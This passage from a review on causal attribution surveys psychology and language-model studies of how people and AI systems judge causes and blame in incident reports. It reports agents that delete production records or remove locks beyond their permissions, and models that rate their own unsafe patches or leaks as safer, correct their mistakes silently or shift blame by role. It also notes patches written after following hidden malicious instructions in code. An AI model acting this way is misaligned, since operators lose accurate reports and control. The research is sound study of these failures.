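In 2021 Tobias Gerstenberg and Simon Stephan extended the simulation account to collisions that did not happen. The more certain participants were that the missing event would have changed the outcome, the more willing they were to call its absence a cause. On their account, expectations affect which missing events people think about. In the omission variant, readers would presumably be more willing to call the agent's silence a cause if they knew that an engineer was awake and had always answered alarms within a minute.

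One story in the collection used by Zhang and colleagues resembles the omission variant. Janet, who works in a factory's maintenance department, forgets to oil a machine. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and knows how to oil it but has no duty to. She leaves it alone, and it breaks down. The accepted answer is that Kate's inaction was a cause. Most of the collection's answers come from published experiments, though the researchers wrote some of the questions themselves. If people do agree with this answer, then noticing a danger can be enough to make someone's inaction a cause, even without a duty. Readers might therefore not excuse an agent that saw the alert and did nothing, even if nobody had told it to watch for alerts.

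People's judgments are less stable when someone removes a safeguard. In one experiment on double prevention, Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. Whether people consider Mike or Peter more of a cause depends on how normal each one's behaviour was. People would therefore probably rate the agent that removed the lock as less of a cause if such removals were routine.

### When one party is an AI system

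*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read stories that all involved a user, an AI system and hacked bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much it was to blame. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

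In the basic story, the user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking. The 50 participants in the first study gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user a rating of 42. The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself, and the third swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

| Story | Causal rating of whoever gave the instruction | Causal rating of whoever did the hacking |
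|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 (human) | 62 (AI) |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 (human) | 80 (AI) |
| User is present, AI chooses both goal and method | 48 (human) | 78 (AI) |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 57 (AI) | 83 (human) |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 27 (AI) | 92 (human) |

The user gives no relevant instruction in the third story, so the 48 is the user's rating. The paper's text and results table differ by up to two points for the last two stories, which doesn't affect the pattern.

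When one party ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, participants considered the human more of a cause than the AI, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Earlier research with two humans had generally found that people saw the person who carried out the act as the main cause, rather than the person who ordered it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assume a human can refuse an instruction but an AI tool cannot. However, letting the AI also choose its own goal made no significant difference, so the ratings do not seem to rise steadily with autonomy.

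In the first story, causal ratings also departed from the but-for test. Participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but their causal ratings for the two differed by 20 points.

The fourth study added the AI's developer, which either had ignored a safety test showing that the system could attack banks or had never run a safety test. Participants judged the developer about equally causal in both cases, and did not rate it significantly below any other party, even though it was far from the hacking. Adding the developer lowered the user's rating but hardly changed the AI's. The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, participants rated the tool's causal role at 78, the model's at 69 and the user's at 25, about half the user's rating when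 the AI was a single system.

The PocketOS case is closest to the second story, since a person set an ordinary task and the agent chose a destructive way to do it. These results suggest that most people would first name the agent as the cause, and that if someone mentioned its developer, they would see the developer as a major cause too and the user as less of one.

A single scenario about a crime is a narrow basis for predicting how people would react to outages. Most of the reasons participants gave in the first study were about intent, foresight, autonomy and broken norms, all of which would be less clear in an accidental deletion. Earlier comparisons of humans and machines also conflict. Carro and Lagnado report that people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers in some studies, judged humans and machines about equally in health care, and blamed a robot less than a human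 or a company for the same decision in farming.

### Do rules belong to the concept of cause?

Researchers agree that rules affect what people say about causes, but disagree about why.

Knobe argues that norms are part of how people think about causes. To judge a cause we have to imagine alternatives, and we find it easier to imagine the professor obeying the rule than the assistant leaving a pen she was entitled to take. This would explain why non-moral norms have the same effect, and why the effect appears even when nothing bad has happened. Knobe and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro have applied the idea to law. *Proximate Cause Explained* addresses an old dispute between formalists, who think proximate cause is a matter of fact, and realists, who think it is a disguised judgment about responsibility. If the ordinary concept of a cause includes norms, a judge could use it sincerely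 and still be relying on a judgment about what people ought to do.

The psychologist Mark Alicke instead sees a bias. People want to blame someone, and they exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. In his 1992 study, participants read about a driver who crashed while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present or a vial of cocaine. Something in the surroundings, such as oil on the road, also contributed to the crash. Participants gave the driver a greater causal role when he was hiding the cocaine, though he drove the same way in both versions. Güver and Kneer, in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, report a similar result for people who break rules that are pointless or have nothing to do with the outcome, and regard it as support for the bias explanation.

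The third explanation is that when people are asked who caused a problem, they may hear a question about who is accountable for it. The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann hold that the experiments' wording is ambiguous in this way. Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose go further and argue that ordinary causal statements about people are normally used to assign responsibility. *Following the FAD* uses their view to criticise three formal definitions of actual causation, including the 2005 Halpern–Pearl version and Halpern and Hitchcock's version with a normality ranking. On variations of one simple story, the results of all three differed from people's judgements. To fix the two that use norms, the study built responsibility into them.

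The effect that Icard and his colleagues predicted is hard to explain on Alicke's view. If people only wanted to condemn rule-breakers, they should raise a rule-breaker's causal rating whether the outcome needed both acts or just one, but they lower it when one act was enough. The cocaine case is hard to explain on Knobe's view, because replacing the cocaine with a present changes neither what the crash depended on nor the driver's speed. Knobe could answer that smuggling cocaine makes the whole trip abnormal, but then almost any dislike of a person could count as a norm. Other critics point out that nearly all this evidence comes from asking people to rate a sentence about a short story, and that moral considerations do not seem to affect some other kinds of causal thinking.

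Part of the dispute may also come from the difference between "a cause" and "the cause". Many philosophers hold that every event the outcome depended on is equally a cause, and that people just pick one to talk about. On that view, participants who name the professor as the cause could also accept that the assistant's act was a cause.

### Which patterns an agent should copy

All three explanations imply that readers will infer something about norms from the word "caused", so an agent can take this into account before the dispute is settled. If the agent writes only "the script caused the loss", some readers will infer that the script did something abnormal and that the agent did not. That sentence is true but misleading if the loss also depended on the agent removing a lock it had no permission to touch.

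Agents can reasonably count redundant causes as causes, as people do. In the transaction variant, most readers would expect the agent to say that its command was a cause, and the command also counts as one under the NESS test. The agent should add that the script alone would have been enough, because readers who use the but-for test, including some courts, need that fact.

An agent explaining a loss can also mention broken rules first, as people do. People at a company want to know about those before the many ordinary conditions that made the loss possible, so the agent's own violations belong near the top.

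But the agent should not let those violations change its account of what the loss depended on. If it copied people's judgments exactly, in the transaction variant it would describe its command as *less* of a cause because the command was forbidden. In the lock variant, it would play down a badly designed script because it had broken a rule, and the company might not fix the script. It can avoid both mistakes by stating the causes and the violation in separate sentences: "My command and the clean-up script deleted the records in one transaction, and either would have been enough. I was supposed to make a copy first and did not."

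Motives should not affect the causal part either. An agent that deleted the records while trying to help caused the same loss as one that deleted them carelessly. The agent also should not copy people's tendency to name actions rather than omissions as causes, because that would make it too easy to leave its own failure to speak up out of a report.

The experiments with AI systems are harder to apply. If a user explicitly ordered the deletion, readers will already tend to see the user as the main cause, and stressing the order will strengthen that tendency. If the agent chose the deletion, readers may overlook an instruction that invited it. In both cases, the agent should quote the instruction and say which decisions that instruction left open, so that readers can see how much the agent decided.

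## How language models do on written cases

Researchers need an answer key to score a language model's causal judgments, and they can get one in at least three ways. They can treat most people's answer as correct. They can derive the answer from a formal definition of causation, such as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Or, if they know the mechanism well enough, they can establish what would have happened without the event in question.

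These standards can conflict even in a simple story. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red wire is not. One day both touch it, and the machine short-circuits. Most people say the black wire did not cause this. But the black wire passes the but-for test, so it is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. And if someone rebuilt the machine and kept the black wire away from the battery, it would not short-circuit. An agent that had permission to remove the lock on the customer records is in much the same position as the black wire.

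### Predicting what most people say

The story of the two wires belongs to the causal judgment task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks for language models. The task has 187 stories, each ending in a yes-or-no question. According to Zhang and colleagues, 141 of the questions are about causes and 46 are about intentions, and the answers come from published experiments on people. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces the original wording, which asks how "a typical person" would answer, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the task the same way. The task therefore tests how well a model predicts people's opinions, and a model could do well on it with a poor grasp of causation.

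The average human score on this test of human opinion is just 69.6 per cent, because the answer key records only which side had the majority. A story that split people 51 to 49 counts the same as one on which everybody agreed, so people lose marks when they side with the minority on a close story. The best human scorer got every answer right. A model that beats the average person is better at predicting the majority's answer, but isn't necessarily a better judge of causes.

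Zhang and colleagues tested six models released in 2023 and 2024. When the models answered directly, they scored between 62 and 69 per cent overall, but the questions about intention raised these scores. On the questions about causes alone, GPT-4o scored 55 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six, scored 67 per cent.

The same researchers then built a larger test, HCR-Bench. They removed 54 of the 187 stories, including those about intention, and added 30 items by asking about a different event in an existing story. GPT-4o rewrote most of the resulting 163 items six times each, with new settings and distracting details, bringing the total to 1,093. In one rewritten story, the two wires became two valves that flood a greenhouse.

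| Model (year of release) | Direct answer | After listing the factors | After applying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 62.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B (2025) | 55.0% | 56.1% | 67.2% |

The right answer is "yes" for 53.8 per cent of the items, so QwQ-32B's direct answers were barely better than saying "yes" every time. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference. Four people who each answered a random sample of 100 items scored 60, 66, 68 and 69 per cent, an average of 65.75. These scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do, since they are much stronger.

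The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores. When asking for direct answers, Zhang and colleagues told each model that it was an expert in "token causality" (another name for actual causation) and that the problem was "logic-based", but they marked its answer against majority opinion. A model that followed this prompt closely would answer that the black wire caused the short circuit, and would be marked wrong.

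### A method that imitates people's judgments

The last two columns of the table come from a method that Zhang and colleagues designed to reproduce human answers. The model first lists the events in the story and their order. For each candidate cause it then decides whether the event was an actual cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, whether it was necessary, whether it was sufficient, whether it broke a norm, and whether somebody did it knowing that it would probably end badly. Finally, an algorithm turns these factors into an answer:

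- If the event was both necessary and sufficient, the answer is yes.
- If it was sufficient but not necessary, there must have been other sufficient events. If they happened at different times, only the earliest is a cause. If they happened together, only the most responsible is a cause, and ties count.
- If it was an actual cause but not sufficient, the answer is yes if it broke a norm or somebody did it knowingly. Otherwise the answer is yes only if its place in the order of events makes it more responsible than every other such cause.
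- If it was neither an actual cause nor sufficient, the answer is no.

In the wires story, the black wire was necessary for the short circuit but not sufficient, since the red wire was also needed. The black wire is an actual cause, so the third rule applies. It broke no norm, a wire has no knowledge, and both wires touched the battery at the same moment, so the answer for the black wire is no. The answer for the red wire is yes because it broke a norm: it was not supposed to be there. Both answers agree with the majority.

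The third rule, which concerns timing, leaves the model to decide whether an earlier or a later event is more responsible, and the explanations that Zhang and colleagues print are inconsistent on this. In one, a man who slips and knocks over a lamp is judged more responsible because he came later in the sequence. In another, an employee who logged in at 9:00 is judged more responsible than one who logged in at 9:30, partly because she came first. People's judgments vary on this too, but an algorithm that leaves the choice open can give either answer.

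The second rule can go wrong when the earliest event is not the first to take effect. When Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Sharon then shoots Victoria, the poisoning comes first but doesn't kill her. The method avoids this mistake only if the model marks the poisoning as insufficient. The researchers' definition requires this because a sufficient cause has to be at least part of an actual cause. But they don't always follow it. In a story about a basketball player who wins a bet with either of two shots, they mark both shots as sufficient and neither as an actual cause.

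The reported improvement on HCR-Bench needs some discounting, because Zhang and colleagues also used the algorithm to check the test. They ran it on the factors attached to each rewritten story, and it produced the answer in the key every time. A model that identified the factors perfectly and then applied the algorithm's rules would therefore almost certainly score full marks on those stories, even if people might judge them differently. For most of the models in the table, listing the factors helped little or not at all, and nearly all of the gain came from applying those same rules.

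The researchers also read 310 of the rewritten stories and found that only two lacked essential information, so the stories are probably coherent. But nobody repeated the original experiments with them. The results on the 187 original stories are better evidence, because their answers existed before the algorithm. GPT-4's score on them rose from 67 to 76 per cent overall, and from 62 to 75 per cent on the questions about causes.

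A method that matches majority opinion can still produce bad incident reports. In one of the stories, a garden owner tells his gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser. Alex tells Benni that this fertiliser is in the green can, which holds a different one, and the plants that receive both chemicals dry out. The accepted answer is that Benni did not cause this. Without the algorithm, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was that he did, though unintentionally, because the plants would not have been exposed to both chemicals without him. With the algorithm, its answer was no, which was scored as correct.

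Benni resembles the agent that trusted documentation describing the real database as a test copy. The operator still needs to know that the agent's command destroyed the records, so Claude's "wrong" answer would have been more useful there.

### Earlier tests of causal stories

Researchers have disagreed about models' causal abilities since at least 2023. That year, Kiciman and colleagues suggested using language models in place of human experts when setting up a causal analysis. Also that year, Nie and colleagues created MoCa, an early collection of stories labelled for factors such as norms and intentions. *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it has 144 stories about causes and 62 about morality.

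Vervoort and Nikolaev contrast this with the work of Gao and colleagues, who thought Kiciman's group had used too little data and overestimated the models. Gao's group concluded that ChatGPT could not reliably identify causes in concrete situations, but could reliably produce plausible explanations of why one thing had caused another. If that is still true of an agent in use, its persuasive account of an incident is weak evidence that it has found the right cause.

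Models may also infer causes where there are none. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this causal hallucination and suggests that it comes from the training text, where writers often mark causal connections with words like "therefore" but rarely say that two events were unconnected. The survey also finds that many evaluations still cover only OpenAI's GPT models or a few others, although different models can fail in different ways.

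### Preemption and double prevention

Few of these collections have separate scores for preemption or double prevention. Vervoort and Nikolaev's 25 neuron diagrams come closer to testing these two kinds of case directly. The researchers turned each diagram into sentences such as "If C would occur at t1, D would occur at t2", and asked whether the last event occurred and what caused it.

These two questions have different standards of correctness. The stated rules fully specify the mechanism, so they determine whether the last event occurs. In tests between July 2023 and March 2024, GPT-4 answered this question correctly for 23 of the 25 diagrams. Identifying what *caused* the last event is harder. GPT-4 got it fully right for only 13 diagrams and GPT-3.5 for one, so a model can evidently work out what happened and still misidentify the cause.

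The researchers tested three newer models in February 2025.

| Model | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023–24) | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (2025) | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 2 | 11 | 12 |

The GPT-4 row is not directly comparable with the others, because Vervoort and Nikolaev asked the 2025 models only for the earliest causes and told them to keep their answers short. They suspect this may explain o3-mini's poor result. The test is also small, and they present it mainly as a demonstration of the method.

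GPT-4 named the right cause in cases of early preemption, where the successful process stops its backup, both with one backup and with two. It was also right about a simple case of double prevention, which had the same structure as the removal of the lock on the customer records.

GPT-4 failed on a more complicated case, in which an event C both creates a threat to the outcome E and cancels it. GPT-4 correctly worked out that the threat, F, never occurred, but then concluded that E did not occur because F did not, although F could only have prevented E. An agent making the same mistake might report that a backup failed because nothing interrupted it.

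The answer key for this diagram is open to dispute. Vervoort and Nikolaev hold that C was not a cause of E, which agrees with many philosophers' intuitions. But C is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. If we hold fixed that the first step of the threat occurred and then remove C, nothing cancels the threat and E does not occur. The antidote in Hitchcock's variant of the bodyguard story counted as a cause for the same reason. A model that applied the modified definition correctly would therefore be marked wrong on this diagram.

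When the researchers rephrased nine of the diagrams in a looser, more conversational style, Gemini's answers mostly stayed the same, but its answer on the simple case of double prevention went from right to partly wrong. All the models were much more likely to fail on the most complicated diagrams, some of which had features that don't appear in the philosophical literature. That could be because those diagrams are harder, or because the models had read about the simpler ones.

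Gemini was better at answering "what if" questions. Vervoort and Nikolaev asked it what would have happened in the same nine diagrams if someone had changed particular events, and 20 of its 25 answers were correct. It usually left everything before the changed event as it was, as Lewis's ban on backtracking requires. This may be the more valuable skill for an agent, because if its answers are right, a reader can apply whichever definition of causation they prefer.

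### Working back from the effect

An agent may know that the records are gone but have lost part of the log, so it has to infer which of the possible causes were present. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 problems of this kind. Each problem had two independent causes of one effect, such as two economic conditions that could each lower a third quantity. The students and models estimated how likely one event was, given the others.

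If the effect has occurred and you learn that one cause was present, the other becomes less likely. This is called explaining away. How much less likely depends on how reliably each cause works and on how often the effect occurs without either. Dettki and colleagues describe this with the formula

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the causes are present and 0 if they are not, m₁ and m₂ are their strengths, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect.

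Suppose that the agent's command and the script each had a 50 per cent chance of running, and that the records were deleted. If each always deletes the records when it runs and nothing else can (m₁ = m₂ = 1 and b = 0), the probability that the command ran falls from 100 per cent if the script did not run to 50 per cent if it did. If each deletes them only half the time and something else deletes them with a probability of 0.3, it falls only from about 68 to 56 per cent.

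The students' average drop was about 10 percentage points, closer to the second case. Most of the models showed a much larger drop, because they treated the stated causes as nearly certain to produce the effect and gave little weight to other possible causes. They also mostly avoided a mistake people often make, which is to change their estimate of one cause after learning about the other when they know nothing about the effect.

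These results don't show that the models reasoned better. The problems gave no base rates or causal strengths, so there is no correct number to compare the answers with. The prompts also didn't specify whether to allow for unstated causes. Considering only the stated causes is reasonable in a puzzle, but in a real incident it could lead an agent to divide suspicion between its own command and the script when an intruder had deleted the records. Explaining away also concerns only whether the command *ran*. If the log shows that it did, the script's presence is not evidence that the command was harmless.

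Dettki and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences to the problems, making them fairly similar to an incident log. Many models then explained away less and made more mistakes about independence, though step-by-step reasoning mostly corrected this. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers with or without the irrelevant text, and even when random strings of letters replaced the variable names. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent unless it reasoned step by step.

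### Judging contributions by force or by effort

When several people or agents contribute to a failure, models and humans may agree on the facts but divide the responsibility differently. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave three OpenAI models descriptions of two contestants trying to lift a box together. Each contestant's force was their strength multiplied by their effort, and the pair succeeded if their combined force was at least the weight of the box. The models rated from 0 to 10 how much blame or credit each contestant deserved, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ratings from an earlier study.

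Suppose Ana and Ben try to lift a box that weighs 10. Ana has a strength of 4 and makes a full effort, while Ben has a strength of 8 and makes half an effort. Each exerts a force of 4, so they fail to lift it. In cases like this, people blamed Ben more, since he could have lifted the box with Ana by trying harder, but the models blamed the two about equally. When both made the same effort, people blamed them equally, but the models blamed the weaker one more.

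The models' ratings differed from people's mostly when the lift failed. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's for successful lifts, but only 0.46 for failed ones. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.20. People's ratings closely fitted a formula that combines how hard each contestant tried with how likely more or less effort was to have changed the result. The force each contestant exerted was the best single predictor of the models' ratings.

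*Actual or counterfactual?*, a 2025 companion paper by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, extended the comparison to ten models from three companies. Larger models were closer to people in judging failures, but force remained the best predictor for most of them. The researchers suggest that it may be harder for models to work out how a failure could have succeeded than how a success could have failed, and that internet text may emphasise results over effort.

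Judging by force resembles Hall's idea of production, which focuses on what each contestant actually did, so it is not a mistake about causation. But it could mislead the readers of an incident report. Suppose two monitoring agents notice the faulty script and each sends one message that nobody reads, but only one of them has permission to stop the script. People would probably hold that agent more responsible, whereas a model that looked only at what each agent did might treat them alike.

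More recent evidence suggests that some models now judge responsibility much as people do, at least in health care. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models and people did not differ significantly in how responsible they held patients for harmful behaviour. Reasoning models also stayed close to people in judging patients' responsibility for the resulting disease, but other models held patients less responsible. However, the models did not base their decisions about care on these judgments. It is therefore safer to ask a model separately what caused an outcome, who was responsible and what should follow.

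### Preferring to do nothing

In the omission variant, an agent sees an alert and stays silent. A model that tends to favour inaction may also be lenient when judging inaction afterwards, though choosing silence is different from recognising it as a cause.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference with 218 pairs of moral dilemmas. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering badly. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if you tell them to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless you stop them. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should say yes to telling the friend in the first version and no to stopping them in the second. Someone who is against killing it should give the opposite answers. Answering no to both means choosing inaction whatever the result, which Lee and colleagues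 count as omission bias. Answering yes to both shows the opposite bias, towards action.

| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same result in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

All 13 models showed some omission bias. The small model Gemma-3-12B had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. Within each of three model families, the larger model was less biased. A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent, since Grok 4.3 favoured action slightly more often than it favoured inaction.

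These percentages overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. For the eight models in their main test, the average rate of bias was 30 per cent on those scenarios but 17 per cent on a random sample from the full pool.

An earlier study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models had a stronger omission bias than people. Lee and colleagues point out that it used only 13 pairs of scenarios and a small set of models. Lee and colleagues' study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the newer models are still more biased than people.

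They also tried four prompts for reducing the bias. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the average rate from 30 to 14 per cent, and asking them to state a moral principle first cut it to 21 per cent. Asking them to argue against their first answer raised it to 40 per cent, and asking them to imagine the reversed situation raised it to 57 per cent. But the two successful prompts also made the models more likely to choose action in both versions, and they didn't work for every model. Stating a principle first raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 49 to 90 per cent.

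Both prompts that made results worse on average had the models give a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues think the models then found reasons to defend it. If the same happens with causal questions, an operator who opens with "Did your silence cause the loss?" may get a quick denial followed by a justification. It would probably be better to ask for a verdict only after the agent has written down what it saw, what it could have done and what an alarm would have changed.

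## How agents judge their own actions

The models in those tests were judging other people's actions. An agent asked about a lost database has to judge its own command, often in the same conversation where it sent it. Experiments from 2026 show that where an action appears in a conversation can change how a model judges it, even when the action is the same.

### Rating an action in the model's own turn

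A language model receives a conversation as one text divided into turns, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are lenient towards their own work by varying where an action appeared in the conversation. In the baseline format, the user presented an action, such as a patch (a change to a program's code), in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In the second, the action appeared in one of the model's own earlier turns, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

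Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on coding tasks and on tasks with email and other computer tools. Each model, in at least some settings, rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the model's own turn. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

Some of the coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

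When GPT-5 rated its own patches in the baseline format, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning it misranked about 1 in 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 in 100 pairs misranked) when the patch was in one of GPT-5's earlier turns, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Most of the drop came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches. This is a problem for incident reports because failing actions are the most likely to have caused a harm.

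Some individual ratings changed much more. In a simulation where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format and at 0 when the leak appeared in its own turn. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In one coding setting, a model was five times more likely to approve an unsafe patch when it had written the patch itself after following malicious instructions hidden in the code.

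Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. The averages usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model or to nobody. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias. In the coding tasks, the bias mostly disappeared when a model rated another model's patch, even if the patch appeared in the rating model's own turn. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' work could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own.

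An operator can avoid much of the problem by copying the action into a new conversation and asking for a judgment there. But Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so their results may not carry over to an agent that has been working for hours.

They also asked about risk and correctness, not causation. But an agent that still thinks its command was safe may well look elsewhere for the cause of a loss. It may also underestimate its blame, which in Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on how likely the agent should have thought the harm was.

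### Correcting a mistake under another label

To explain a loss, an agent often has to identify a false belief it acted on. The agent at PocketOS, by its own account, acted on the false belief that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning and told the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the statement, character for character, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

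| Model and task | Corrected in its own reasoning | Corrected under the most effective other label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 87% (memory) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |

At least one of the other labels produced a significant improvement in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and the best label added 23 to 93 percentage points. Each combination had only about 30 problems, and choosing the best of several labels after seeing the results makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

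Drawing attention to the statement did not fully explain the gain. Repeating the statement inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the correction rate by only about 7 points, which was not significant. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors reduced the rate from 17 to 3 per cent.

Models that failed to point out the mistake often reached the right answer anyway. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the statement but had not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as a claim they could reject. A silent correction may be enough for arithmetic, but in an incident, an agent could realise that a volume is shared and avoid deleting it again without ever telling its operator that it had believed otherwise.

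The researchers kept only problems on which the model had already failed to correct the planted mistake without being told to check, so these percentages don't show how often models miss their mistakes in ordinary use. In a small extra test, DeepSeek-R1 identified every mistake, even in its own reasoning, which suggests that some models have little to gain from relabelling.

Presenting an agent's past reasoning as somebody else's may help it notice errors, but it isn't a complete safeguard. Qwen2.5-72B normally accepted a false statement from memory in about 3 per cent of cases, but this rose to 70 per cent when it was given a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it. An operator who pastes in a log and vouches for its accuracy could have a similar effect.

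### Cast as actor or auditor

A model's verdict can also change when a prompt gives it a different role. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) borrows the idea of actor–observer asymmetry from social psychology. According to this idea, someone who is late blames the traffic, while an onlooker blames that person's laziness.

For the study, GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures with no definite cause. In half, a human gave an agent a task. In the other half, one agent planned the work and another carried it out. One coding case depended on what "clean up" meant. Each model judged each record twice, once as the agent that had acted and once as an outside auditor. Both times, it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent's own fault) and an external one.

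| Model | Human–agent: verdict changed with role | Human–agent: agent blamed in both roles | Agent–agent: verdict changed with role | Agent–agent: agent blamed in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6 | 94 | 26 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 72 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18 | 79 | 28 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 83 | 39 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33 | 51 | 32 | 32 |
| QwQ-32B | 21 | 74 | 29 | 28 |

In 22 of 100 human–agent cases, GPT-5 blamed circumstances when it was the actor and the agent when it was the auditor. It did the reverse in only one. The counts were closer in the 100 agent–agent cases, at 23 and 10. Some verdicts would probably have changed by chance if the researchers had asked twice in the same role, but chance should produce about as many changes in each direction.

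In cases involving humans, GPT-5.1 looks the most consistent, but only because it nearly always blamed the agent. It blamed the agent in both roles in 94 cases and never blamed circumstances in both, although it had written the cases to be ambiguous. It may have made the agent's mistakes more obvious than the human's, which would also help explain why the other models blamed the agent so often. The models may instead be biased in favor of humans. Consistent answers are of little use to an investigator if the model always blames itself.

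These results are compatible with the finding that stated authorship hardly affects ratings of code, because the tasks were different. A model rating a patch can inspect it for faults, while Li and colleagues chose cases where the evidence supported either answer, so a small influence could decide the verdict. The models were also playing a role and had not carried out any of the actions.

A model can change its verdict without contradicting itself. If a user writes a vague instruction and an agent interprets it badly, both can pass the but-for test. A model that names the instruction in one role and the interpretation in the other may only be choosing which cause to mention. The study allowed only one answer, so its results can't show whether the model did this or changed its judgment about what the failure depended on.

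### Training a model to give the same verdict in both roles

Li and colleagues report that telling agents to be objective tends to make them offer defensive excuses, and that making them argue the opposite case leads them to blame themselves without grounds. They instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write down its first reaction, challenge it using the evidence and then reach a verdict. Training rewarded the model, which they call ReTAS, for following this format, assigning fault correctly and answering the original question correctly.

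The training data came from questions about financial reports and databases. One program retrieved evidence and a second used it to answer. The researchers labelled a failure external if necessary evidence was missing, and internal if the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong.

On the financial questions, training raised the accuracy of the model's attributions from 51 to 71 per cent. When the model judged cases from both roles, the share with the typical actor–observer pattern fell from 23 per cent before training to 5 per cent after. On the database questions, accuracy rose from 33 to 61 per cent and the pattern fell from 22 to 10 per cent. In the ambiguous agent–agent failures, which the model had not seen in training, the pattern fell from 29 to 11 cases in 100.

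In 12 per cent of the financial cases and 22 per cent of the database cases, the model still changed its verdict when its role changed. Its accuracy on database questions is also less impressive than it looks, because 672 of the 1,034 evaluation questions had been answered correctly and so had no fault to assign. If the reported accuracy covers all 1,034 questions, a model that always reported no fault would score 65 per cent.

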